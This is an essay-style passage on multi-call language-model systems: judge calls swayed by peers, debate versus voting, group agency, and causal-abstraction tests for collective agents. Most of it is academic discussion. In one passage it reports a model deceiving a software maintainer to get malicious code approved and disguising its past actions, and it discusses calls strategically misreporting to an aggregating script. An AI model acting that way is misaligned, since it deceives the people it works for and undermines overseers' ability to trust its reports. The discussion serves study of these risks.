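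The answers a judge call reads can sway its decision. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one "representative" call a question with a known answer, along with the answers and reasons of five peers. The researchers covertly instructed zero to five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but accuracy collapsed once there were three. When all five peers argued for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Longer arguments and more capable opponents reduced accuracy further, and a reasoning model in the representative's role was also susceptible.

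The representative had full authority, yet in effect it often followed the majority. Its system is formally a dictatorship of one call, but if that call adopts whatever most of its peers say, the system behaves much like a vote and can have a vote's inconsistencies when the questions come one at a time. The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact tipping point may have moved. The test is easy to repeat on any judge call by changing the workers' outputs and checking whether the verdict changes with them.

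An ordinary panel vote has the opposite weakness, because a single judge that detects a problem cannot change the result. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judge models that check claims against evidence and may answer that the evidence conflicts. A panel of three wrongly committed to one side in 27 cases, and in 13 of them two judges had outvoted one that declined to take a side. A stricter rule, under which the panel commits only if no judge reports a conflict, caught 89% of the conflicts. However, this rule in effect gives up completeness, which lowered its accuracy on claims with a clear answer to 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a direct verdict.

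### Debate over several rounds

In a debate, each call receives the others' answers before the system chooses one. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. Each call first answers alone, then in every later round receives the question and the debate so far and answers again. The debate stops when all the calls agree. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, the script takes a majority vote. Debate changes the answers that go into the vote, but not the voting rule. If the calls end up unanimous on every question and each call is consistent, the system is consistent too. If they are not unanimous, the system still has all the difficulties of voting.

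Theorists disagree about whether discussion improves accuracy. Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more accurate than a majority vote on the initial answers, assuming that at least one initial answer comes from the right understanding of the task and that the calls' answers are independent given such an understanding. In their experiments, debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on one benchmark from 77.8% to 81.8%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on another from 81.8% to 74.0%. In the model of *Debate or Vote* (2025), debate leaves a call's belief in the right answer unchanged on average, so essentially all the improvement comes from the vote.

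*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) suggests that the results of deliberation depend heavily on which models take part. In the experiment, three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated 100 conference papers, looked for sabotage in the records of AI agents, and forecast 44 outcomes of the 2026 football World Cup. Each model first answered alone, then groups of three exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus. On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the same three models' first answers. For the jars, the mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.195 to 0.164. The football forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a betting market, although the models had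 no news from the preceding year.

The gain disappeared when a group consisted of three copies of one model. On the jars and the papers, the tasks that included such groups, their consensus was no better than the average of their first answers. This matters for products like the five-call system, whose calls may all run on the same weights. In three of the four tasks, the best single model's independent answers were also more accurate than the mixed group's consensus. But the best model was Google's for the jars and the football and Anthropic's for the papers, so a developer could not have confidently picked it in advance.

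Debate also removes information that a script could use. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven judge models decided whether pieces of code were correct, then saw each other's verdicts and decided again. Before the debate, the majority was right in 65% of the closest votes and in 86% of the others, so a narrow vote was a sign that a case needed checking. One round of debate removed most of the disagreement among the judges.

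### Do the calls reason together?

Accuracy is no help as a measure when a question has no agreed right answer, as with many questions of policy. For these, political scientists have developed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies, before and after a discussion. For each pair of participants $i$ and $j$, the index compares how similar their ratings $C$ are with how similar their rankings $P$ are:

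$$DRI = 1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. If two people's considerations correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings at 0.7, that pair alone gives a score of 0.8. If their rankings correlate at only 0.2, the score is −0.2. People who disagree can still score well if they disagree about the policies roughly as much as about the considerations.

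*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,980 runs with groups of five model agents. The runs cover 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, 11 model configurations and three conditions (no discussion, a basic prompt, and a detailed prompt that spells out the norms of good deliberation), with five runs of each combination. The discussions were about as polite and well argued as human ones. With the detailed prompt, the index rose by about 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. It rose most on a practical question about a bridge and fell on some ethically contested topics.

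The groups also started with only about a third of the human diversity of views. Human participants moved closer together as they talked, whereas the model agents stayed where they were or drifted slightly apart. In a smaller pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas drawn from real survey answers. Diversity rose above the human level, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people had moved further on the policies. Assigning different roles therefore produces different opinions but does not by itself make the calls integrate them.

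A group could score high on this index and still face the discursive dilemma. The three judges in the contract case agree completely on how the premises bear on the verdict, but their majority verdict still contradicts their majority judgments on the premises.

### Looking for the dilemma in language models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the discursive dilemma in language models, which would have calls judge some premises and a conclusion and a script compare the majorities. The closest result is from *Who can we trust?* (2026), which measures how often a single judge model's comparisons of texts are inconsistent, as when it ranks text A above B, B above C, and C above A. Pooling several models tends to reduce these inconsistencies because their individual errors average out. The discursive dilemma, however, arises among judges that are each consistent, and in the supplier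 example, more votes make it worse.

Inconsistent majorities are likely to be rare in some systems and common in others. In computer simulations by Kopecky and Betz, groups with very diverse opinions often reached them when the evidence left room for several reasonable positions, while polarised groups seldom did. In the extreme case of two united camps, the larger camp wins every vote, so the group adopts that camp's consistent view. Calls to similar models usually start with similar opinions, which should keep the risk low. But mixing models, which made deliberation worthwhile in the experiment with jars and papers, also makes opinions more diverse and may raise the risk again.

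An experimenter could test this directly with little compute. They could take a question with two agreed premises, ask a model about both premises and the conclusion in one prompt, sample it a few hundred times, discard any sample that contradicts itself, and check the observed frequencies against List's three inequalities. The same procedure would work if the premises were claims about a predictor's accuracy and the causal effects of an act, and the conclusion were how many boxes to take.

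## When a multi-call system counts as an agent

A decision theory applies to something that has beliefs and values and chooses between options. A script that counts the answers from 101 model calls produces an output, but it is not obvious that the script believes or values anything. Before we ask which decision theory such a system follows, we need a way to tell whether it is an agent.

### Conditions of agency

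List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions. It has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that encode how it would like things to be (its goals), and a capacity to act in its environment on the basis of both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and therefore walks to the kitchen meets all three. In List's view, so do many animals, some robots and some companies. The definition does not mention consciousness, and List treats moral agency as more demanding. It is reasonable to apply the theory to software, since List suggests that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence, and his book with Pettit uses a robot as its motivating example of an agent.

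Defenders of group agents mostly use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to decide whether something has such states. An observer takes the "intentional stance" towards a thing by assuming that it is rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires. If these predictions are reliable over a wide range of cases, the thing counts as an agent, whatever it is made of.

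The rival strategies are the design stance, which means predicting that a thing will do what it was built to do, and the physical stance, which means predicting its behaviour from what it is made of. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* illustrates both with a computer keyboard. Someone taking the design stance predicts that pressing the L key will put an L on the screen. Someone who knows that water has got into the machine can use the physical stance to predict that it won't. Dennett's favourite example of the intentional stance is a chess program. Tracing its circuits would take far too long, but a decent player who assumes that the program knows the rules and wants to win can often guess its next move.

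List's argument that some groups really are agents has two premises:

- Nobody can make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as agents.
- If nobody can explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, that is a provisional reason to believe that it has the property.

So we have a provisional reason to believe that these collectives are agents. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason, and a better theory could overturn that belief too. List argues that agency is indispensable by pointing out that economists model firms as rational maximisers and scholars of international relations model the Cold War as a game between two players. The argument doesn't cover every collection of people. Treating the pedestrians in a street as one agent explains nothing, and when workers go on strike together, the agents are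 still the individual workers. Disagreement among members doesn't count against treating a group as an agent, provided that doing so still explains what the group does.

Some philosophers reject such a thin notion of agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports Manuel Velasquez's objection that only conscious individuals literally have intentions, while groups have them only in an "as-if" sense. Enactivists hold that an agent must be a system that maintains itself and sets its own norms, and they conclude that current language models are not agents. These objections deny agency to the single call as well as to the system, so they give no reason to treat the two differently. They also don't address whether a system's choices conform to a decision theory.

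### Three designs

Suppose a company holds a single vote, asking 101 language-model calls whether to accept a supplier's offer, and a script prints the majority answer. The company's aims appear in each call's prompt, but nothing in the script represents them, and it would count votes on any other question in the same way. An observer can already calculate the odds of each result from how often individual calls give each answer, and attributing beliefs to the system would not improve that forecast. If the company used the same vote for hundreds of purchases, the observer might predict the results by treating the system as a careful buyer, but that assumption would predict a single call's answer about as well. It would also fail whenever the majorities on connected questions contradicted each other, because the script cannot detect contradictions.

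In a second design, an orchestrator call creates the subtasks, reads the workers' findings and places or declines the order. While the job lasts, this system plausibly meets all three of List's conditions: the findings represent the offer, the instruction to get a good deal supplies a goal, and the order is an action. But the orchestrator call has the findings and the goal in its own prompt, so it may be the only agent in the system.

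In the third design, the system persists from one decision to the next. Suppose the company's purchasing system keeps a ledger of its past judgments. In March, it records the rule that the company buys only from suppliers with an audited safety record. In May, it records that firm K has no such audit. In June, three of five worker calls, which don't receive the ledger, vote to buy from K because its price is excellent. A checking call compares the vote with the ledger and finds the conflict. The script then lists the possible repairs (drop the rule, reopen the finding about K, or refuse the purchase), asks a new set of calls to choose one, and updates the ledger.

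This loop supplies the group-level feedback that Pettit thinks a rational group needs. Each voter in a discursive dilemma is consistent, so the voters can find the contradiction only by looking at the combined results. Pettit's preferred remedy, as Moen describes it, is for the members to learn how the votes went, deliberate, and vote again in a way that makes the group consistent. Pettit and List see members who do this as parts of a group mind that is reflecting on its own attitudes.

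List and Pettit call one version of the remedy the straw-vote procedure. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, contrasts it with rules that settle conflicts in advance, such as the premise-based procedure or a chairperson's right to decide. Those rules can make the group's judgments consistent without anyone considering whether this conflict is a reason to give up the rule, the finding or the purchase.

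The second vote can fail to produce a clear winner when there are three possible repairs. Suppose one call ranks them, from best to worst, as dropping the rule, reopening the finding and refusing the purchase. A second call ranks them reopen, refuse, drop, and a third ranks them refuse, drop, reopen. Majorities then prefer dropping to reopening, reopening to refusing, and refusing to dropping. Flanagan notes this limit. A developer can break the cycle with a fixed rule, such as having the script pick the repair that changes the fewest ledger entries, but the system is then following a mechanical rule after all.

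In human groups, much of the pressure towards consistency comes from the members, who need the group to succeed. A call that ends after a minute is unaffected by a contradiction that surfaces long afterwards, so the developer has to supply the pressure through the code. Human groups also raise the puzzle of how a collective can decide to reason as one before it is an agent that can decide anything. The purchasing system avoids this puzzle because the developer builds in the correction step before the first call runs.

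The persistent system is the best candidate of the three. Anyone who knows its ledger and purpose can predict that it will refuse K's next offer in September, even if the company has switched models by then and every call from the spring has ended. No single call's beliefs could explain this pattern, since no call lasts that long.

### Members who vote strategically

Moen denies that describing human groups as agents helps explain what they do, because their members are themselves agents who may misreport their views on the premises. In one example, a three-member committee decides whether to give an academic tenure, which requires good research and good teaching. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another only at research, and the third only at teaching. If all three voted honestly, they would face the familiar dilemma, and the committee's procedure would determine the outcome.

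Suppose, however, that the two doubters care most about the tenure decision. Each then votes "no" on both research and teaching, and the committee refuses tenure whether it uses a premise-based procedure, a conclusion-based one, or one that picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' votes. If they instead care most about getting their views on research and teaching adopted, they vote "yes" on tenure where the procedure makes that useful to them, and the committee grants tenure under all three procedures. The decision therefore depends on what the doubters care about, and it would be a mistake to explain it by the committee's own reasoning.

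Strategic voting can also make a group's official beliefs absurd. Moen imagines a political party whose members all accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Most of them oppose a policy for reducing emissions, and they know that the party will derive its position on the policy from votes on the premises. They therefore vote against the premise about warming, and the party denies something that every member believes. An observer who takes the intentional stance towards the party expects its beliefs to follow the evidence, so the denial looks like a malfunction. The members' opposition to the policy easily explains it.

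List and Pettit know about strategic voting, and they hope that groups can develop an ethos in which members approve of honesty and disapprove of manipulation. Moen finds this unrealistic, especially where most members like the result of the manipulation. But he concedes that if members simply preferred honesty, the group's attitudes would depend on its correction rule, and we would need to treat the group as an agent to understand how it functions.

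Model calls may meet this condition more easily than people do. A worker call has no career or constituency to protect, and a narrow prompt that omits the conclusion and the aggregation rule gives it little opportunity to manipulate the result. A developer can therefore use the prompt to achieve some of what List and Pettit hoped to achieve through an ethos.

Strategic voting doesn't require interests outside the task, though. If a worker's role prompt tells it to protect the company from bad suppliers, and it knows the aggregation rule, it has a reason to report an unfair price when its real worry is the safety record. According to a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute that Fourie describes, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued its assigned goal in a security test by inventing several identities, trying to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and altering its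 earlier activity to look harmless when challenged. A model that deceives people to complete its task might also deceive a script. Calls that see one another's answers may also misreport in order to conform. List and Pettit show that a slight preference for conformity can lead a whole group to affirm something that each member disbelieves, if each expects the others to affirm it. The judge calls that gave way to a wrong majority in Ko and colleagues' experiment suggest that language models face this risk. Moen's objection therefore still applies to systems whose calls know the stakes and the rule, or that debate in rounds, but it has much less force against systems with narrow prompts.

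Moen also has to explain why the same argument doesn't show that individual people aren't agents. People deceive themselves too, and some economists model a person as a far-sighted planner in charge of several short-sighted "doers". He replies that these are strategies of one person, and that nobody contains smaller agents with beliefs and desires of their own. If that is the relevant difference, a system whose calls have no stake in the result is more like a person than a committee.

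This reply has a drawback. If calls are no more agents than neurons are, then a system trivially follows a decision theory that none of its calls follows, just as a person does things that no neuron does. The comparison is interesting only if a call is enough of an agent to have a disposition in a case like Newcomb's problem. Calls plausibly are, since a developer can give one the problem and record how often it takes a single box. But Moen's objection depends on calls wishing to control what the whole system answers, which is different from being disposed to answer in a certain way.

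### When one member decides for all

A group under a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are the dictator's. Defenders of group agency accept this, and Moen extends the point to any group that a fixed subgroup or a simple majority controls. The objection applies well to the pipeline. If the orchestrator call reads everything and decides, an observer can attribute the decision to that call without leaving anything out.

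The orchestrator's dependence on its workers for its beliefs is weak evidence that the system is an agent separate from the orchestrator, since a human dictator also depends on advisers. There would be stronger evidence if the orchestrator decided differently when it read all the original documents itself in one long prompt. The division of labour would then help explain the answer. If the answers stayed the same over many cases, the workers would have saved time or money without making the system a separate agent.

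The situation changes if a script runs the pipeline and each worker has the final word on one matter. Moen discusses a case of this type, which he takes from Dietrich and List. Here is a version with two workers, where the company should accept an offer if and only if the price is fair and the supplier is reliable:

| | Fair price? | Reliable supplier? | Accept the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price worker | yes | no | no |
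| Record worker | no | yes | no |
| System | yes (from the price worker) | yes (from the record worker) | yes |

Both workers would decline, but the system accepts. In the pay-sacrifice case the group also goes against its members' unanimous view, but that case needed three premises and a majority vote on each, whereas here two members are enough. Moen argues that the intentional stance does badly in such cases, because an observer would expect the group to share the unanimous view of its well-informed members. He adds that such cases are rare, which may be true of human groups, but most pipelines with specialised workers have this structure. An observer who ascribes to the system the beliefs "the price is fair" and "the supplier is reliable" predicts its answer correctly, while one who asks the workers for their overall opinion gets it wrong. A critic of group agents can still predict the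 answer by noting which worker has authority over which question, so the case shows that ascribing beliefs to the system is useful, but not that it is necessary.

Dictatorship also means less when the dictator lasts for only one job. If one orchestrator call decides in March and another in September, the system's attitudes reduce to those of two different calls, and we still need to explain why they agree. The ledger might be the reason. But if both calls run on the same weights, they might agree without it, because the model already tends to favour audited suppliers. The developer can separate these explanations by changing the model while keeping the ledger, and then emptying the ledger while keeping the model. Human organisations rarely allow such a clean comparison, because nobody can replace all the staff and leave everything else unchanged.

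### Groups that cannot speak for themselves

Flanagan accepts that there are group agents but denies that they are wholly rational. He starts from the impossibility theorem, which shows that no acceptable rule for combining members' votes guarantees a rational result. People ascribe intentions to courts, parliaments and boards all the time, usually by applying such a rule, so some of the intentions they ascribe are either not rational or not the product of a rule. List and Pettit hold that group agents are rational and conclude that a group's attitudes are not a systematic function of its members' attitudes. Flanagan instead holds that a rule does determine the group's intentions, and he accepts that some of them are not rational.

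His reason is that we learn a group's intentions differently from a person's. A person can tell us her intentions, so we can learn them without knowing anything about her neurons. A prime minister's spokesman, for example, can pass on what the prime minister told him in private. But a company's spokesperson can learn what the company intends only from what its members decided and from the rule that turns those decisions into the company's. So we can identify a group's intention only by relying on such a rule, and some of the intentions we identify this way will not fit the group's beliefs.

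Practice seems to support this. In a 1949 case, *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater*, the United States Supreme Court reached a result that no consistent majority reasoning supported. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but nobody doubted that the court had made a decision. People are much more reluctant to say that a group intends something when its majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Flanagan therefore proposes, as a minimal standard, that a group's intentions must be free of such cycles but need not fit its beliefs.

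One possible reply is that a group can acquire a voice. Pettit (2023) counts authorising a voice and constructing one among five elements of group agency. A multi-call system has a voice in the everyday sense, since its last call may write "I recommend declining". But that call has access only to what its prompt contains. Unless it makes the decision itself, it is like Flanagan's spokesperson, who reports what the votes or the ledger imply and can misread them.

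Flanagan's premise about rules is thus at least as plausible for software as for companies, and usually easier to check, because a developer can read the rule in the script. The step from rules to irrationality is weaker. He grants that a group using the straw-vote procedure, which is itself a rule, would presumably have rational intentions, but says that hardly any real group uses it. A court with inconsistent majorities, for example, doesn't take another vote on which judgment to revise. A developer, however, can write that vote into the program. Flanagan's conclusion therefore fits the one-off vote, and any pipeline that never checks its answers against one another, better than it fits the purchasing system with its ledger.

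Decision theories require an agent's ranking of its options to fit its probabilities. A group that is rational only in Flanagan's minimal sense may rank its options consistently without meeting this requirement. Evidential and causal theorists disagree about which probabilities should guide a choice, but they agree that some should.

### Irreducible, or only complicated?

*Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) criticizes the argument from the impossibility theorem to irreducible group agents. In Alexander and Morley's reconstruction, List and Pettit hold that most groups must cope with any combination of opinions and reach complete, consistent judgments, so these groups have to give up either anonymity or systematicity. If a group gives up systematicity, its judgments are supposedly irreducible to its members' judgments.

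Alexander and Morley reject this last step. If the group's view on one question depends partly on its members' views on other questions, the explanation becomes longer, but it still refers only to members. Under the premise-based procedure, for example, anyone who knows the rule and the members' votes on the premises can work out the conclusion. They also studied how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgments, and found that each of the theorem's four conditions can fail there in ways easily explained by what individuals do. They conclude that those who believe in irreducible group agents now have to show that some real group is one.

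List and Pettit can answer that they never meant anything stronger. They accept that a group's agency depends wholly on its members, and they call its autonomy "epistemological rather than ontological". They claim that we have little chance of following what a group agent is disposed to do, or of arguing with it, if we think only about individuals. Alexander and Morley reply that a merely practical limit, if that is what this is, is not very interesting, because "irreducible" has traditionally meant more than "very hard to reduce".

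On this point, the objection is stronger against software than against groups of people. Nobody can record every thought of a company's board, but a developer can log every prompt and output in a multi-call system and read the script that connects them. The developer can therefore, in principle, explain the system's behavior in terms of its calls, except for what happens inside each call. List's first premise holds for such systems only if "indispensable" is weakened to something like "needed for some purposes".

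That weaker claim is still useful. A developer asked why the purchasing system refused K's offer in September could produce the log of several hundred calls, or could answer that the system has a rule against unaudited suppliers and believes that K has no audit. Unlike the log, the short answer implies that the refusals would continue with a different model and would stop if K passed an audit or someone deleted the rule. Causal abstraction turns this idea into a formal test. Pettit himself, in work with Frank Jackson, argues that explanations at different levels complement each other and that which is better depends on the purpose. Dennett treats a chess program as an agent even though it is as open to inspection as the purchasing system.

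The objection therefore counts against irreducible agents but not against agency in Dennett's sense, which is enough for asking whether a system follows a decision theory. A script that always returns "one box" would be easy to predict from its design, so treating it as an agent would add nothing. A system whose choice between one box and two depended on the predictor's accuracy, the sizes of the prizes and its own earlier conclusions about causes would be a much better candidate, even if its developer could explain every step.

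### What counts as a member

All these arguments assume that we know what the members are. With people this is obvious, but philosophers disagree about which entity connected with a language model, if any, has beliefs or desires. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, survey the candidates. Applied to the five-call system with its planner, three workers and judge, all running on the same weights, they give different counts:

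| What the subject is | Members in the five-call system |
|---|---|
| The model, defined by its architecture and weights | one |
| The hardware that runs the model | depends on how the provider spreads the work over its machines |
| The model as it runs in one conversation (a "virtual instance") | five |
| A thread of instances that take over one conversation from each other | five, if no call continues another's conversation |
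| A persona, or character, that the model adopts | depends on whether the three workers share one |

Each candidate has problems. One model behaves so differently in different contexts that no simple set of beliefs and desires predicts all its outputs. The hardware is an odd subject because a single conversation may move between data centres, while one chip may serve many conversations at once. David Chalmers favours threads, because a provider can switch models mid-conversation. Jonathan Birch thinks the computing steps within a conversation are too weakly connected psychologically to form any lasting subject.

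Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Birch. When a model processes a new piece of text, it also draws on stored internal results from the earlier pieces, which carry far more information than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step at position 101 has 64,000 links to these stored results. This somewhat supports treating the conversation as the unit, though Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views involving personas.

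Their argument implies that the calls in a multi-call system are less closely connected than the steps within a call, because calls normally communicate through text. That is a reason to treat the single call as the member. A practical reason is that a call is the smallest unit that an experimenter can give a complete decision problem and get a complete answer from. But if the model is the subject, a system built on one set of weights has only one member, which answers the same question several times under different prompts. A judgment that differs from every call's output would then be more like a conclusion that one person reaches after considering a question from several sides than a verdict that every judge on a court rejects.

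## A formal test for a collective agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use causal abstraction to test whether a group, such as the purchasing system with its ledger, is an agent in its own right. They build a detailed model of the group, with a separate decision-maker for each member, and a simpler one, with a single decision-maker for the whole group. The group counts as a collective agent if the single decision-maker behaves rationally and the two models make the same predictions, including about the effects of interventions.

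### A mouse that adapts

The test builds on a definition of individual agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants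 cheese will start heading left.

Models of this type have variables for events in a single trial, such as the direction the mouse chooses and the square it reaches, and variables for *mechanisms*, which fix how each event depends on other events. The mouse's policy and the slipperiness of the ice are both mechanisms. The mouse can adapt if the experimenter changes where the cheese usually is, but not if the experimenter moves the cheese in one trial after the mouse has settled on a policy. A causal game is a causal model in which some of the events are decisions by agents with goals.

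### When is a decision-maker an agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues define agency relative to a utility function $U$ and a rationality relation $R$. The rationality relation lists, for each setting of all the other mechanisms, the policies that a rational agent with that utility might adopt. A decision-maker is an $(R,U)$-agent if its actual policy is on the list in every setting. In most of the paper, $R$ is best response. The agent holds the other mechanisms fixed at $c$ and chooses a policy $s$ with the highest expected utility:

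$$s \in \arg\max_{s'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s',\,c}[U]$$

The mouse satisfies this if $U$ is 1 when it gets the cheese and 0 when it doesn't.

Unfortunately, everything else also qualifies as an agent for some choice of $U$. If $U$ is constant, every policy is a best response, so even the rock and a script that always prints "one box" are agents. Describing them this way leads to no false predictions, but it doesn't help predict what they will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it behaves differently, given the same inputs, in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock and the script, but a system that changes its policy erratically whenever its surroundings change still qualifies if $U$ is constant. Users of the test should therefore also check that some policies are not best responses under the chosen $U$.

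### Two models that must agree

To compare the detailed model with the simple one, we need a translation between them. A value mapping $\tau$ translates events, for instance three workers' votes into the group's "accept". An intervention mapping $\omega$ translates changes to mechanisms, for instance new instructions for each worker into a new goal for the group. The simple model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one if, for every change $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

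$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*;\, \omega(y)\big)$$

where $V$ and $V^*$ are the events in the two models. In other words, we can change the parts and then summarise the result, or we can summarise the change and work out the result in the simple model, and both routes must give the same probabilities. The equation must also hold when nobody changes anything. If the detailed game has several equilibria, the simple model needs a matching set. An abstraction is *strong* if every possible change in the simple model corresponds to at least one change in the detailed one.

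Interventions are necessary because past behaviour often fits several goals. Suppose a multi-call system has always bought from the cheapest supplier, who has also always been the most reliable one. These purchases fit a desire for low prices and a desire for reliability equally well. If we make the cheapest supplier unreliable and tell the system, its next choice will fit only one of these desires.

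### Neither part wants the reward

Actor-critic learning is a common design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither has the goal of maximising the reward itself, but the pair seems to pursue it. According to Kenton and colleagues, Paul Christiano raised this as a puzzle in 2019. A reasonable-looking diagram of the system, with the critic as the only agent, implied that the system had no incentive to influence its environment.

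Suppose there are two actions and two states, one good and one bad. The reward arrives with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad one. The first action leads to the good state with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

so the actor takes the second action. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the predictions swap and the actor switches to the first. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same two choices. Kenton and colleagues had suggested modelling the pair as one agent, but gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model for all values of the four probabilities, and that its single agent is a best-response agent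 whose utility is the reward. A multi-call system in which one call predicts how well each option would work and another picks the option with the best forecast has the same structure.

The proof covers changes to the environment but not sabotage of the critic, because the simple model leaves the critic out. If somebody made the critic report 0.1 for the better action, the actor would take the worse one, and the simple model cannot represent that change. The detailed model also assumes that the critic predicts both actions correctly, although its score depends only on the action that the actor takes. If the critic were right about the worse action but greatly underestimated the better one, the actor would never try the better action. The critic could then keep a perfect score indefinitely while the pair failed to maximise the reward.

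### Five countries and a thousand voters

Most groups will fit the one-agent model only approximately, so Jørgensen and colleagues also try measuring how well it fits. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ is the world total. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and everyone suffers from the total. The experimenters then reduce people's appetite for pollution (the $a_{ci}$) by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

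In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network receives the changes to all 1,000 citizens and returns each country's new appetite for pollution as a single number. The simple model uses these numbers to predict how much each country will pollute. The researchers trained the network on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. As a baseline, they predicted that interventions would not change pollution levels.

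| Voting mechanism | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments between them make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses whatever maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has exactly the form of a country's utility in the simple model, so the abstraction is exact and the remaining error comes from estimation. Median voting has no such guarantee, but its results were nearly as predictable. Under random dictatorship, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. The country acts just like that citizen in any single draw, but its utility function changes with the next draw, and the network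 cannot determine which citizen is deciding. A multi-call system that returns the answer of one randomly chosen call should be hard to model as a single agent for the same reason, unless the calls largely agree.

The percentages are not degrees of agency. The baseline ignores the interventions altogether, so any model that reacted to them sensibly would beat it, whether or not it treated countries as agents. There is also a problem with the flexibility of the network. In the simple model, a country's pollution in equilibrium is

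$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_c - \delta_c Q$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the appetite that the network supplies and $\delta_c$ is how strongly the country reacts to the world total. For any pollution levels whatsoever, setting $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$ reproduces them exactly. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore fit any deterministic voting rule, including an absurd one. The low error for median voting shows that the outcomes depend on citizens' preferences in a learnable way, which is less than showing that a country pursues a stable goal. A stricter test would let each country's appetite depend only on its own citizens, and then check whether the model predicts how the country reacts to changes abroad.

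Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found an extreme version of this problem inside neural networks. They prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for a grammatical task that such models can't do. Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no restrictions on $\omega$ in their definition, because they think the right restrictions depend on the application. For a multi-call system, a sensible restriction would be to fix the translation before the experiment, for example by specifying that lowering the predictor's accuracy from 99% to 50% in every worker's prompt counts as the same reduction for the system.

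### When no collective agent can emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 gives conditions under which a strong abstraction cannot contain a non-trivial collective agent:

- The parts that make up the group's decision have policies that never respond to changes in other mechanisms.
- The simple model loses no information about the inputs to that decision.

The proof starts with any two situations in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each corresponds to some arrangement of the detailed model. The parts have the same policies in both arrangements, so the same inputs lead to the same outputs with the same probabilities. The abstraction loses no information about the inputs, so this still holds when we summarise the outputs as one decision. The group's policy is therefore the same in any two situations, so the group is at most a trivial agent.

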